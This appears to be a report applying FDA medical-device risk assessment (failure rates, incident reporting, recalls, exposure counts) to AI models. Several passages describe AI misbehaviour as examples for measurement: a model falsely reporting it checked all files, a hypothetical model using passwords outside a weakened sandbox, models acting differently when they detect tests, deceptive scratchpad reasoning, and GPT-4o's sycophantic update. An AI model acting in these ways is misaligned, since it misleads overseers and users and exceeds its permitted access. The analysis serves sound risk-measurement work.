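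Assuming a software failure probability of 1 is meant to stop a manufacturer from dismissing a hazard by calling the bug unlikely, and to direct attention to what would happen after a failure. It is not a prediction that the software will fail every time, and using it to calculate the expected number of patients harmed would be badly misleading. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, replacing the 2% malfunction rate with 100% raises the expected number harmed from 10 to 500. The assumption also does not specify whether the software fails once per patient, per day or per use.

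The FDA's software policy still gives likelihood a limited role. The agency asks for more documentation when a software flaw could create a hazardous situation with a "probable" risk of death or serious injury, but it uses that word only to exclude purely hypothetical risks. The manufacturer must judge whether the risk is probable as if no safety measures were in place.

IEC 62304 is an international standard for medical device software that the FDA recognizes. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, the 2006 edition stated that there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failure with traditional statistics, and required manufacturers to assume a probability of 100%. The institute calls this requirement "highly problematic" and argues that realistic estimates are possible. It reports that the 2015 version deleted the requirement.

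The deletion seems to have changed less than this implies. LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells software testing tools, reproduces the decision tree that manufacturers now use to assign software to a safety class. All software starts in Class C, the strictest. The manufacturer decides whether a software failure could create a hazardous situation, evaluates any safety measures outside the software, and then judges whether a failure would still result in unacceptable risk. None of these steps requires estimating how likely the software is to fail, so in practice the manufacturer still assumes that it will.

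These policies apply to software before it is sold. The FDA states that its 2023 guidance does not cover the documentation it may need to evaluate software problems after sale, including corrections and removals. By the time of such an evaluation, someone has usually found the bug, and the manufacturer can search its records for the conditions that trigger it. The manufacturer may then have a good answer to the 2016 worksheet's question about how often a specific failure occurs. The FDA's reluctance to estimate software failure rates is therefore a stronger reason for caution when using the three factors before an AI model's release than when a regulator is responding to a known fault.

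The likelihood of a cybersecurity failure is even harder to estimate, because it depends on someone trying to cause the failure. Under the FDA's current cybersecurity guidance (FDA, 2026), manufacturers assess exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness, instead of the probability of an attack. Past incidents are a poor guide to that probability. A weakness may go unused for ten years, and then attackers may use it widely within a week of someone publishing instructions. The likelihood that people will deliberately misuse an AI model is hard to estimate for the same reason.

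### What would count as a malfunction in an AI model

Like other software, a general-purpose AI model has the same flaws in every copy. However, developers usually run models with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce a good answer nine times and a bad one the tenth. A tester can therefore measure the failure rate for one prompt by repeating it, much as an engineer test-fires a batch of injectors. But testers cannot try everything a user might type, and many prompts have no agreed correct answer.

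The FDA's definition of a malfunction requires a specification or an intended use, and the FDA takes the intended use from how the company labels or markets the device. A company that markets an AI model for almost every kind of office work, study and conversation has not defined an intended use in this sense. A published behaviour policy, a stated use or a legal duty might take its place.

Some developers publish policies on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These policies resemble the claims on a device's label, and they cover conduct that no accuracy test would detect. For example, a model asked to check 100 files for errors might check only 60 and report that it has finished.

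A model that openly declined the job would have behaved correctly under a policy that allows refusals, even though it would have checked none of the files. The malfunction is the false report, and people would need a policy on honesty, not just the number of files checked, to identify it.

Because developers write their own behaviour policies, a company could lower its malfunction rate by relaxing its rules. Policies also leave a lot to judgement, so two graders may disagree about whether an answer breaks them. Raman and colleagues argue that a risk threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Many sentences in a behaviour policy would not meet that standard.

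A stated use is closer to what the FDA relies on, and it works well for a product built on a general-purpose model, such as an assistant that summarizes patients' records. The same output can be a failure in one product and acceptable in another. Raman and colleagues point out that false statements do little damage when a model is helping someone write fiction, but can be dangerous when it informs a legal decision. They also consider sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to the user's views, to be as much a behaviour as a malfunction, because some applications put helpfulness first.

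The malfunction rate is therefore a property of the application, not the underlying model. This makes the rate hard to define for a general chatbot, whose users may go from a recipe to a question about chest pain in a single conversation. A developer could also disclaim medical use in its terms of service while knowing that millions of people ask the chatbot medical questions.

An advantage of legal duties is that developers do not write them. The car whose manufacturer programmed it to roll through stop signs met its design specification but broke traffic law. For AI models, one limit Raman and colleagues propose is that a model should not comply with requests for illegal toxic content. But the law does not cover most wrong answers, it differs between countries, and a court may take years to decide whether a company broke it. Some outputs also become unlawful only because of how a person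 uses them.

Since none of these is enough alone, it makes sense to state the rule for what counts as a malfunction along with the rate. Another laboratory could check the claim that "in 3% of test scenarios, the model used passwords that it had no permission to use", whereas "the model malfunctions 3% of the time" means almost nothing without a rule.

### What a measured failure rate describes

Researchers have published failure rates of this narrower kind. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Khatun and Brown found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, agreed with incorrect statements between 4.8% and 26% of the time. This breaks a clear rule that a model should not agree with a false statement. GPT-3 is far too old for the figures to describe current models, but the highest rate is more than five times the lowest, so a single average would have hidden large differences.

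A rule about actions can be just as clear. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a model can run programs without affecting other systems, so its boundary can serve as the specification. In a hypothetical test, a developer deliberately weakens a sandbox, runs 1,000 scenarios in it, and finds that the model uses passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 30 (3%).

With 1,000 scenarios, random variation alone gives the 3% figure a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. If a second model scored 3.2%, the developer could not tell from these results which model was safer. The developer would need nearly 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3% and 3.2% at 95% confidence.

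Taken at face value, 3% is 3,000 times the failure rate that the FDA's injector target allows. The comparison is unfair to the model, though, because the two tests measure different things. The injector test imitates ordinary use, while the sandbox test makes the failure easy and then counts how often it happens. The 3% is a conditional probability, and the rate in real use depends on how often a real sandbox has such a weakness:

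**Rate in real use = probability of an opening × probability that the model uses it**

If one real session in 1,000 gave the model an opening, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would cross the boundary in about 3 sessions per 100,000. If one session in ten gave it an opening, it would do so in about 300 per 100,000. The test measures only how often the model crosses the boundary when it has an opening. A company that runs the model would have to estimate how often openings occur from its own systems. Device manufacturers similarly separate the probability of a hazardous situation from the probability that it leads to harm.

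### Why a test result may not carry over to real use

Evaluators usually choose scenarios to provoke failures, and the average failure rate depends on the mix. If the developer in the example added an equal number of scenarios in which the model had no way out of the sandbox, the 3% would fall to 1.5% without any change in the model. Statistical methods for putting limits on a model's errors have a related weakness. Raman and colleagues describe conformal prediction, which compares new inputs with a set of known examples and can guarantee a maximum error rate, but only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

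The wording of a prompt also affects how likely an AI model is to malfunction. Kapoor, Henderson and colleagues (2024), whom Raman and colleagues cite, call this sensitivity a crucial challenge and recommend involving end users in evaluations. Engineers can specify the range of conditions an injector must withstand, such as a minimum and maximum temperature. Prompts have no comparable scale, and people keep inventing new ways to use a model after its release.

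Each update can change the rate again. According to Raman and colleagues, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can undo a model's safeguards. Improving one behaviour can also worsen another. They cite evidence that training meant partly to reduce false statements made a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy. When an injector's design changes, the FDA expects the manufacturer to identify the affected branches of the fault tree and update their data. An AI developer has no such tree, so it cannot safely assume that the old results still apply to any part of the new model's behaviour.

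Raman and colleagues warn that testing AI models one at a time may produce disproportionately low measures of risk, because models can behave differently when they interact with other models and systems. Multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents would miss failures that arise only when agents interact.

The most unusual problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas an injector behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a patient's kitchen. In an experiment described by Raman and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) gave a commercial language model a hidden scratchpad for working out its responses to the user, and found deceptive reasoning in it. Laine and colleagues (2024) have built a set of tests that measures, among other things, whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use.

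Suppose that the model in the sandbox example suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios. The violation rate in the remaining 10% could then be anywhere from zero, if none of the violations occurred there, to 30%, if all of them did, and the overall rate would still be 3%.

Neither extreme is likely, and the direction of the effect is uncertain. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse if it concludes that the environment is artificial and that breaking out will hurt nobody. It would be useful to compare the violation rates in the two groups of scenarios, though this would cover only suspicions that the model expressed.

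Raman and colleagues proposed a limit for this problem in 2025. Unless there is strong evidence that a model is aligned, they would treat it as an intolerable risk once it can tell evaluation from real use with at least 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They present the limit as preliminary. Results from a small test would be easy to misread, because a model that guessed at random on 100 prompts would get 60 or more right about 3% of the time.

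Frequent suspicion alone does not show that a model has passed that limit. A model that suspects a test in 90% of evaluations and also in 90% of ordinary sessions cannot tell them apart. If it still suspects a test in 90% of evaluations, its accuracy on an even mix of evaluations and real sessions reaches 60% only if it suspects a test in no more than 70% of the real sessions. A developer therefore has to measure suspicion in ordinary use as well as in tests. Raman and colleagues also note that a model could hide its awareness by answering such questions at random.

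### Sampling real use and reporting upper bounds

The most direct remedy is for a developer to check a random sample of real sessions against a stated rule. The sample then represents the prompts that users send, and the model has no artificial environment to detect. This is also much cheaper than testing injectors, because reading a record doesn't destroy a product. A popular chatbot would very quickly produce the 299,572 sessions needed for the FDA's injector target.

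At that scale, another program would have to judge the sessions. Suppose one session in 100,000 contains a failure and the program wrongly flags one good session in 1,000. A million sessions would then contain 10 failures and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Human reviewers could check the false alarms. Missed failures are a worse problem because nobody would see them. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues in which ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. A program with those success rates would miss 13% to 33% of the failures.

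Developers can estimate how many failures the program misses by planting known failures in the sample and counting how many it catches. If it catches half, they should double their estimate of the failure rate. However, planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, especially when a model has concealed what it did.

Sampling has two limits that more grading will not remove. It requires at least a limited release, so it suits the FDA's postmarket method better than a decision made before anyone has used the model. It also requires access to the sessions, and Raman and colleagues note that developers cannot monitor models whose weights they have published, because anyone can run a copy on their own computers.

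The result should include an upper bound as well as a best estimate. If reviewers confirm 5 failures in 100,000 randomly chosen sessions, the best estimate is 5 per 100,000, but the 95% upper bound is about 10.5, and it rises to 21 if the grading program catches only half of all failures. Raman and colleagues suggest a similar rule for measuring how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. A developer can compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold, and should collect a larger sample if the interval overlaps the threshold.

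An upper bound accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for an unrepresentative sample. A bound from a test in a weakened sandbox would apply only to weakened sandboxes, and a bound from October's sessions would apply only to the model people were using in October. Each published figure should therefore come with the model version, the dates, the rule and how the developer chose the cases.

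Where none of this is possible, a developer could follow the FDA's approach to software and set the probability of failure to 1. The developer would assume that the model will try to leave its sandbox, and test whether the sandbox would stop it. The safety argument would then not depend on the 3% from the sandbox example or on whether the model had recognized the test. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's built-in safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them. IEC 62304 likewise considers only the safety measures outside the software.

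Assuming that the model will fail works best when there is a barrier to test. Engineers can attack a sandbox and repair the weaknesses they find. When a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, the only barrier may be the reader's judgement, and assuming that every answer is wrong would not help a regulator decide which products to worry about. For failures of that kind, there is no good substitute for measuring the failure rate in real use.

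## Probability of harm: what incident reports can and cannot show

Bench tests can measure how often an injector fails, but not how often a failure hurts a patient. To estimate that, the FDA relies largely on information from others. Its 2016 guidance lists medical device reports, inspections, published research, clinical studies and registries (databases that follow patients who have a particular kind of device) among the possible sources.

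### How reports reach the FDA

Besides deaths and serious injuries, a manufacturer must report any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report after learning of the event. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes redacted reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It planned to replace MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System in May 2026. FDA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, that they receive 2 to 4 million reports a year (GAO, *Medical Device Recalls*, 2025).

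Many reports begin as complaints to the manufacturer, which must decide whether each one meets the threshold for a report. Its complaint files therefore contain events that never reach MAUDE, but FDA inspectors can read those files when they visit the manufacturer.

Incident reports can work well for detecting hazards, and sometimes a few clear descriptions are enough. In 2022 FDA staff evaluated reports that a silicone breathing tube sometimes failed to ventilate patients, and wrote to health care providers about it. Two days later the manufacturer issued a safety notice, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

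Estimating a probability takes much more. On its web page *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns that nobody can work out how common an event is, or what caused it, from the reports alone. The reasons are easier to see in a formula:

**Probability of harm per patient = (reports of harm × share the device caused) ÷ (share of such harms that anyone reports × number of patients exposed)**

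MAUDE supplies only the number of reports. In an invented example, it contains 100 reports of injury from one device, and an analyst has to guess the other figures needed to estimate the probability of harm.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported injuries that the device caused | 20% | 50% |
| Share of such injuries that anyone reports | 50% | 10% |
| Injuries the device caused | 40 | 500 |
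| Patients exposed | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Probability of harm per patient | 0.04% | 5% |

None of these guesses is absurd, and the two answers differ by a factor of 125.

### Missing denominators

In the implant example, the FDA could judge the likelihood of risk because the manufacturer told it that surgeons had implanted 3,000 devices. MAUDE does not record how many devices have been used. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) analyses all 8,617 MAUDE reports, up to August 2026, on a type of catheter that removes blood clots. The researchers sorted the reports by keyword and found 2,806 about a device that broke or came apart, about twice as many as the 1,293 about a torn or punctured blood vessel. The 1,293 vessel injuries would be a rate of 1.3% if doctors had performed 100,000 procedures, but 0.13% if they had performed a million. The researchers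 therefore present their results as relative rates. They also caution that some manufacturers report more readily than others.

Without knowing how often a device is used, it is also hard to tell whether a change to it made it more dangerous. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its manufacturer added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about the system by then. It has since received at least 100, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Reports rose from roughly 3 a year to 25. If surgeons also used the system about nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the AI was at fault.

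### Unreported and late events

Surveys of health professionals suggest that many events go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools such surveys and finds that about 45% of respondents had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. These are percentages of people rather than events, so a nurse who saw ten events and reported one counts as someone who reports. The two averages also come from different sets of surveys, whose results vary widely. The true share of events reported could therefore be much lower than the 38% obtained by dividing the second figure by the first.

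Manufacturers sometimes fail to report as well. GAO describes a 2023 inspection of a company that made warming blankets for hypothermia patients, where an FDA inspector learned that some blankets had overheated and burned people. The company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. ProPublica has reported that Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before it began a recall and did not tell the FDA about them.

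Some researchers deal with under-reporting by treating the MAUDE count as a minimum. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) uses 14 years of reports to put a lower bound on how common adverse events were. This is reasonable for events that happened during surgery, but less reliable for harm that the robot caused, since some reported injuries may have had another cause.

Other reports arrive late. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined 4.43 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. They compared the date manufacturers said they had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

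| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because of missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes the reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were confirmed late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

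Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on Class III devices, the riskiest class, were late, compared with 6.9% for Class I, the least risky. The study could not determine why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays hurt anyone. It also covered only reports that eventually arrived, so it missed events that manufacturers never reported.

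Reporting delays matter most when a fault is new. About 11% of the reports with usable dates reached the FDA more than six months after the manufacturer knew of the event. An analyst who counted reports six months after a group of events would therefore miss about one in nine, and far more for the products whose reports were most often late.

### Whether the device caused the harm

*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes a definition of an adverse event as an unfavourable outcome that occurs during or after treatment but is "not necessarily caused by it". MAUDE labels each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and readers can easily infer a cause from the label that nobody has established.

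*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several misleading labels in reports on devices that use AI. Two reports on a blood glucose monitor were labelled "death", but in one the family had clarified that the death was unrelated to the monitor, and in the other nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. A heart scan analysis that missed a serious problem was counted as an injury from the device, but the company investigated and blamed a human analyst. Some malfunction reports involved a user's mistake, such as using an expired test strip.

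Misuse is still a risk, and a confusing design can cause it. An analyst should include reports of misuse when estimating the harm from the product as people use it, but exclude them when estimating the harm from faulty software. MAUDE's three labels do not separate misuse from faulty software.

An absence of reports can be just as hard to interpret. One of the FDA's examples is a faulty biological indicator, a test that hospitals use to check that a steam sterilizer has worked. The FDA had received no reports of infection or injury related to the indicators, but a patient with an infected wound, or the patient's doctor, would have little reason to suspect a test in the sterilizing room. A properly maintained sterilizer should work whether or not the indicator does, which gave the FDA better evidence about the probability of harm than the absence of reports did.

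### A backlog of unread complaints

In the FDA's aesthetic-device example, even the manufacturer did not know what its customers had reported. Inspectors found a backlog of complaints that the company had not evaluated to see whether they required a report or an investigation. Other investigations were overdue. Inspectors had found some of these problems at the previous inspection, and the company did not respond to the inspectors' written findings.

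The inspectors read a sample of the complaints themselves. Some patients had suffered adverse events of varying severity, but the complaints did not make clear whether the device was responsible. The company could not say how many complaints involved adverse events, so the FDA also lacked a reliable count of harms. It concluded that it "could not determine the likelihood of risk for the device".

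Similar devices had a low likelihood and severity of harm, and the FDA provisionally judged that this one added little risk, though it noted that it was not very certain. It sent the company a warning letter and planned to investigate whether the device had harmed anyone. If the FDA had treated the lack of confirmed injuries as proof that the device was safe, the company would have benefited from not reading its complaints.

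The FDA was much more confident in another example, which involved a system for stabilizing the spine. It found only two unevaluated complaints, neither involving a death or serious injury, and a search of MAUDE found no reports linking the device to such harm. The search is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the company that left the complaints unevaluated was also responsible for submitting many of the reports. As a more independent check, the FDA reviewed the company's data and found that the device was performing within its specifications.

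### What MAUDE contains on AI-enabled devices

Babic and colleagues found only 943 reports in MAUDE for 823 AI-enabled devices between 2010 and 2023. About 91% were malfunctions, 9% injuries and 0.2% deaths. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. The researchers warn that these devices were not necessarily the worst, since their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. A remote heart monitoring system had just two reports, but both were for failures to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could be fatal.

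Many reports also lack basic facts. Among reports on AI-enabled devices, 32% omitted the date of the event, compared with 22% for devices in general, and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation, compared with 13%. None of the AI reports gave the location of the event, but about 90% of reports on all devices also omit it. Location matters for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

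Some AI faults cannot be detected from a single case, a larger problem that better forms would not solve. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program has not necessarily failed, because its estimate left a 20% chance of that result. But if it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, the program is clearly wrong, and nobody who saw only one of those patients could have known.

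Clinicians may also stop using a bad program without reporting it. If a triage tool gives unhelpful advice, doctors may ignore it, and the regulator will never learn that it failed.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are another source of evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903.

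| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of 182 recall events came within 12 months of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorization to recall |
| Association between recall and a lack of clinical evidence | Odds 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard 1.39 times as high where information was missing (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

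The timing figures measure different things because Lee and colleagues counted every recall, including repeat recalls of the same device. The 43.4% may also exaggerate how early recalls come, because many AI-enabled devices are new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can only have had a recall in its first year. Their survival analysis allows for this and still shows an early peak. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, and another 3.1% had their first recall over the next two years, roughly half the first year's rate per year.

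It is less clear whether a lack of clinical testing leads to recalls. Lee and colleagues found a strong association, but Ren and colleagues' interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. They still describe the risk as increased because they required only an 80% probability that it was. In their data, devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. Some of these recalls may have been unrelated to AI.

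Recall rates may understate how often devices go wrong. The overall rate looks low, at 10.3% for more than 31,000 submissions through the 510(k) route in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024). But newer products have had less time to go wrong, and Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. Problems that a company can fix overnight may therefore rarely appear in recall data.

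Recalls also depend on manufacturers. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and the manufacturer itself had identified the problem in 96% of them. FDA officials told GAO that they often lack the staff to review the progress reports that companies send during a recall. Most importantly, a recall is evidence of a problem and may happen before anyone is hurt, so a recall rate of 5% is very weak evidence of how likely a patient is to be harmed.

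### Incident data on general-purpose AI

Regulators of AI outside medicine have less information than the FDA. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting as a first step towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation, and cites the FDA's systems as one model for such reporting. It also mentions the AI Incidents Monitor, a public tool from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Developers have their own logs, and some new laws require them to report serious incidents to a government. Each of these sources lacks something that the formula for the probability of harm requires.

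| Source | Number of uses | What happened to the person | Which cases are likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Unknown | Sometimes known, if someone has followed up the case | Ordinary harms that attract no attention |
| Developers' logs | Known to the developer | Usually unknown once the conversation ends | Harms that occur later or to someone else |
| Reports required by law | Unknown unless the developer adds it | Known for the incidents reported | Harms that are too minor to report or that the developer never notices |

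Public incident databases are useful for learning what can go wrong with AI, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because one dramatic failure may attract dozens of articles while thousands of bad answers about medication attract none. The number of reports could rise because AI is becoming more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are more interested in it.

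Developers' logs have the opposite weakness, because they are much better evidence of malfunctions than of harm. A company can count the conversations in which its model gave wrong advice about chest pain, and it knows how many conversations there were in total, but it does not know who went to hospital. Outsiders usually cannot check the logs, and a developer that never searches them is in the same position as the aesthetic-device company with its unread complaints.

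Reports required by law should be more consistent, because a law can define what counts as an incident and penalize a company for hiding one. But a legal duty does not seem to be enough, since device manufacturers have had one for decades and at least 13.5% of the reports in Everhart and colleagues' study were still late. A law that covers only serious incidents would also leave out the near misses and minor failures that make up most of MAUDE. Malfunctions were about 65% of the reports in that study.

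### Why harm from advice, persuasion or code is hard to trace

A surgeon who removes a broken implant can send it to a laboratory for examination, though the cause of the failure may remain uncertain. The hospital knows which patient had it, when the operation took place and often which batch it came from, so investigators have a short list of people to contact.

Advice leaves much less evidence. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his chest pain, reads that he probably has indigestion, and goes to bed. He has a heart attack during the night. The chatbot's answer may have delayed his treatment, but he might have gone to bed anyway, or found the same advice on a website. His doctors may never learn about the conversation. Even with a full transcript, an investigator would have to judge what he would have done without the chatbot's answer.

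Harm from persuasion is harder still to trace, because it may happen gradually over many conversations, and people often don't know what changed their minds. If someone who has talked to a chatbot for months stops taking a prescribed drug, a reviewer may not be able to identify any single reply as the cause. Family, friends and other websites will have influenced the person too.

Code leaves a better record, since programmers usually keep a history of changes. But a programmer may edit the AI's code, a colleague may approve it, and an error in it may cause no trouble until another part of the program changes a year later. The people it hurts may be customers who have never used the AI model and don't know it was used in writing the software, so they have no reason to complain to the model's developer.

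In all three cases, the harm also happens without AI. People ignored chest pain and wrote faulty code before chatbots existed. When a harm is common and has many causes, individual reports, however many, cannot show how much of it a product caused. That requires comparing the product's users with similar people who did not use it.

### Evidence that would give a probability

For medical devices, the main alternative to waiting for reports is active surveillance, in which analysts search health records and insurance claims for signs of harm. These records also include patients who had the device and came to no harm, so analysts can estimate the share of patients harmed. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (2019) describes machine learning methods that extract this information from records continuously and need only a small set of hand-labelled examples to check the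 results.

The FDA has begun to build an active surveillance system for devices. In *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), GAO found that the system would start with a few devices, and that the agency had trouble funding it and identifying the patients who use a device. Patients are hard to identify partly because few health records include the device's unique identifier, as Eglovitch (2024) explains in a news report on the audit.

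The FDA can also require a manufacturer to run a study after approval, or to follow up with its users. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a drug delivery system agreed to contact every user every 90 days and ask about malfunctions. This costs more than waiting for complaints, but it reaches people who had no problem as well as those who did.

An AI developer could do something similar by asking a random sample of consenting users what happened after they received medical advice. Hospitals could also record which model and version contributed to each decision. Linking those entries to patients' later health would allow the kind of group comparison that reveals a badly calibrated program. For a consumer chatbot, this would require matching private conversations to medical records, which few users may agree to.

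A case-control study needs less data. Researchers start with people who have suffered a harm, find similar people who have not, and compare how many in each group had used the product. Suppose they interview 200 heart attack patients who reached hospital late and 200 who arrived promptly, and find that 60 of the late group and 40 of the prompt group had asked a chatbot about their symptoms. The odds of arriving late would be about 1.7 times as high for chatbot users, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.7.

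Converting that ratio into a probability requires knowing how often patients who don't consult a chatbot arrive late. If 10% of them do, odds 1.7 times as high imply that about 16% of patients who consult one will arrive late. Even so, the chatbot might have caused none of the delay, because people with mild symptoms may be more likely both to consult a chatbot and to put off going to hospital.

Randomization removes that problem, because patients are assigned by chance to use the product or not. Researchers can then estimate the added risk without deciding whether the device caused each adverse event. If 3% of patients have an adverse event with the device and 2% have one without it, the best estimate of the added risk is one percentage point. Researchers have run randomized trials of AI medical devices, and *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*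 sets out a plan for reviewing the errors and harms in those trials.

Detecting rare harms requires very large trials. If a harm normally affects 1 person in 10,000 and a product doubles that rate, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Most implants could not be tested in a trial that large. A popular chatbot has enough users, and its developer could randomly assign them to two versions of the model. The trial would measure the difference in harm between the two versions, not the total harm from using a chatbot. The developer would still have to find out what happened to the users and to anyone else their decisions affected. If the harm comes from faulty code, the victims may be another company's customers, so researchers would have to track the software rather than the programmers who wrote it.

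## Number of people exposed, with a worked calculation for a chatbot

The number of people exposed is usually the easiest of the three factors to estimate for a medical device, because the manufacturer knows at least how many devices it has shipped. AI developers often have better records of their users. However, an AI system can harm people who have never used it, and a single change to a model can raise the risk for all its users on the same day.

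### Counting exposure for devices

The FDA's worksheet also covers the number of units on the market and their market share, but the number of units is only a starting point for counting patients. Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 50,000 faulty home monitors. If 8,000 are still in warehouses and owners have thrown away 2,000, then 40,000 remain in use. If each serves 1.5 patients on average, because some people in the same household share one, the exposed population is 60,000.

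Counting the devices in a recall doesn't measure how much each patient was exposed. In June 2021, Philips began recalling several million breathing machines, made over about twelve years, because their soundproofing foam could break down and release particles or gases into the air that patients breathed. Some patients had used a machine every night for years, while others had used one briefly and given up.

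The FDA therefore lists the length of exposure as a separate factor. This period runs from when patients first encounter the risk until someone has "successfully addressed" it, so it does not end when a manufacturer announces a recall. If the faulty monitors harm one patient in 20,000 each month, they will harm about 3 of the 60,000 patients a month. They would harm about 9 patients if a remedy took three months to reach everyone, and about 54 if it took 18 months.

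Sometimes the FDA accepts a longer exposure because the alternative is worse. In its sterilizer example, the manufacturer expected fixing the faulty indicators to reduce the supply for 18 months, and hospitals were already delaying surgery. The FDA let hospitals keep using the indicators during the shortage, with modified instructions that made each use safer.

A remedy can also change who is exposed without making the device more accurate. In the radiation therapy example, the device was 80% more effective against certain aggressive cancers than other technologies, so the FDA left it on the market with a new warning for the subgroup at higher risk. Suppose 10,000 patients would have the treatment if there were no warning, including 1,000 in the subgroup, and it damages healthy tissue in 5% of the subgroup and 1% of the rest. The expected number harmed is then 50 + 90 = 140. If the warning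 leads 800 of the subgroup to choose another treatment, the number falls to 10 + 90 = 100, plus any harm from the other treatment.

### Rare failures at a billion uses a day

Suppose a billion people use an AI system once a day and it fails once in 100,000 uses, the failure rate the FDA recommends for emergency injectors. The system would fail 10,000 times a day, or 3.65 million times a year. To average less than one failure a day, it would have to fail less than once in a billion uses.

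A billion users is realistic, since OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Not all of them use it every day, but those who do may send many messages.

The FDA wrote its guidance to help decide which problem to deal with first, and the number of people exposed is useful for that decision. If two chatbots fail equally often and one has a thousand times as many users, it will harm about a thousand times as many people, so an inspector who can investigate only one should normally choose the larger. The larger chatbot will also help about a thousand times as many people, so the number exposed is a much poorer guide to whether a product is worth having.

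The EU AI Act (2024) uses the number of users in a similar way. Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, a designation that brings extra duties for its developer. The criteria include the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that this reach has a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The criteria also include the model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it, so a model with few users can still qualify.

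### When one update reaches everyone

If the 10,000 daily failures were independent of one another, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 100. It would almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300, a range narrow enough for a hospital or an insurer to plan for.

But the users of a chatbot share the same model, so the failures they encounter can have a common cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

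The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The exposure lasted about five days by the FDA's definition.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. That is a rough upper limit on the number of people exposed, since some of them will have used other models or not opened ChatGPT on those days. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update harmed.

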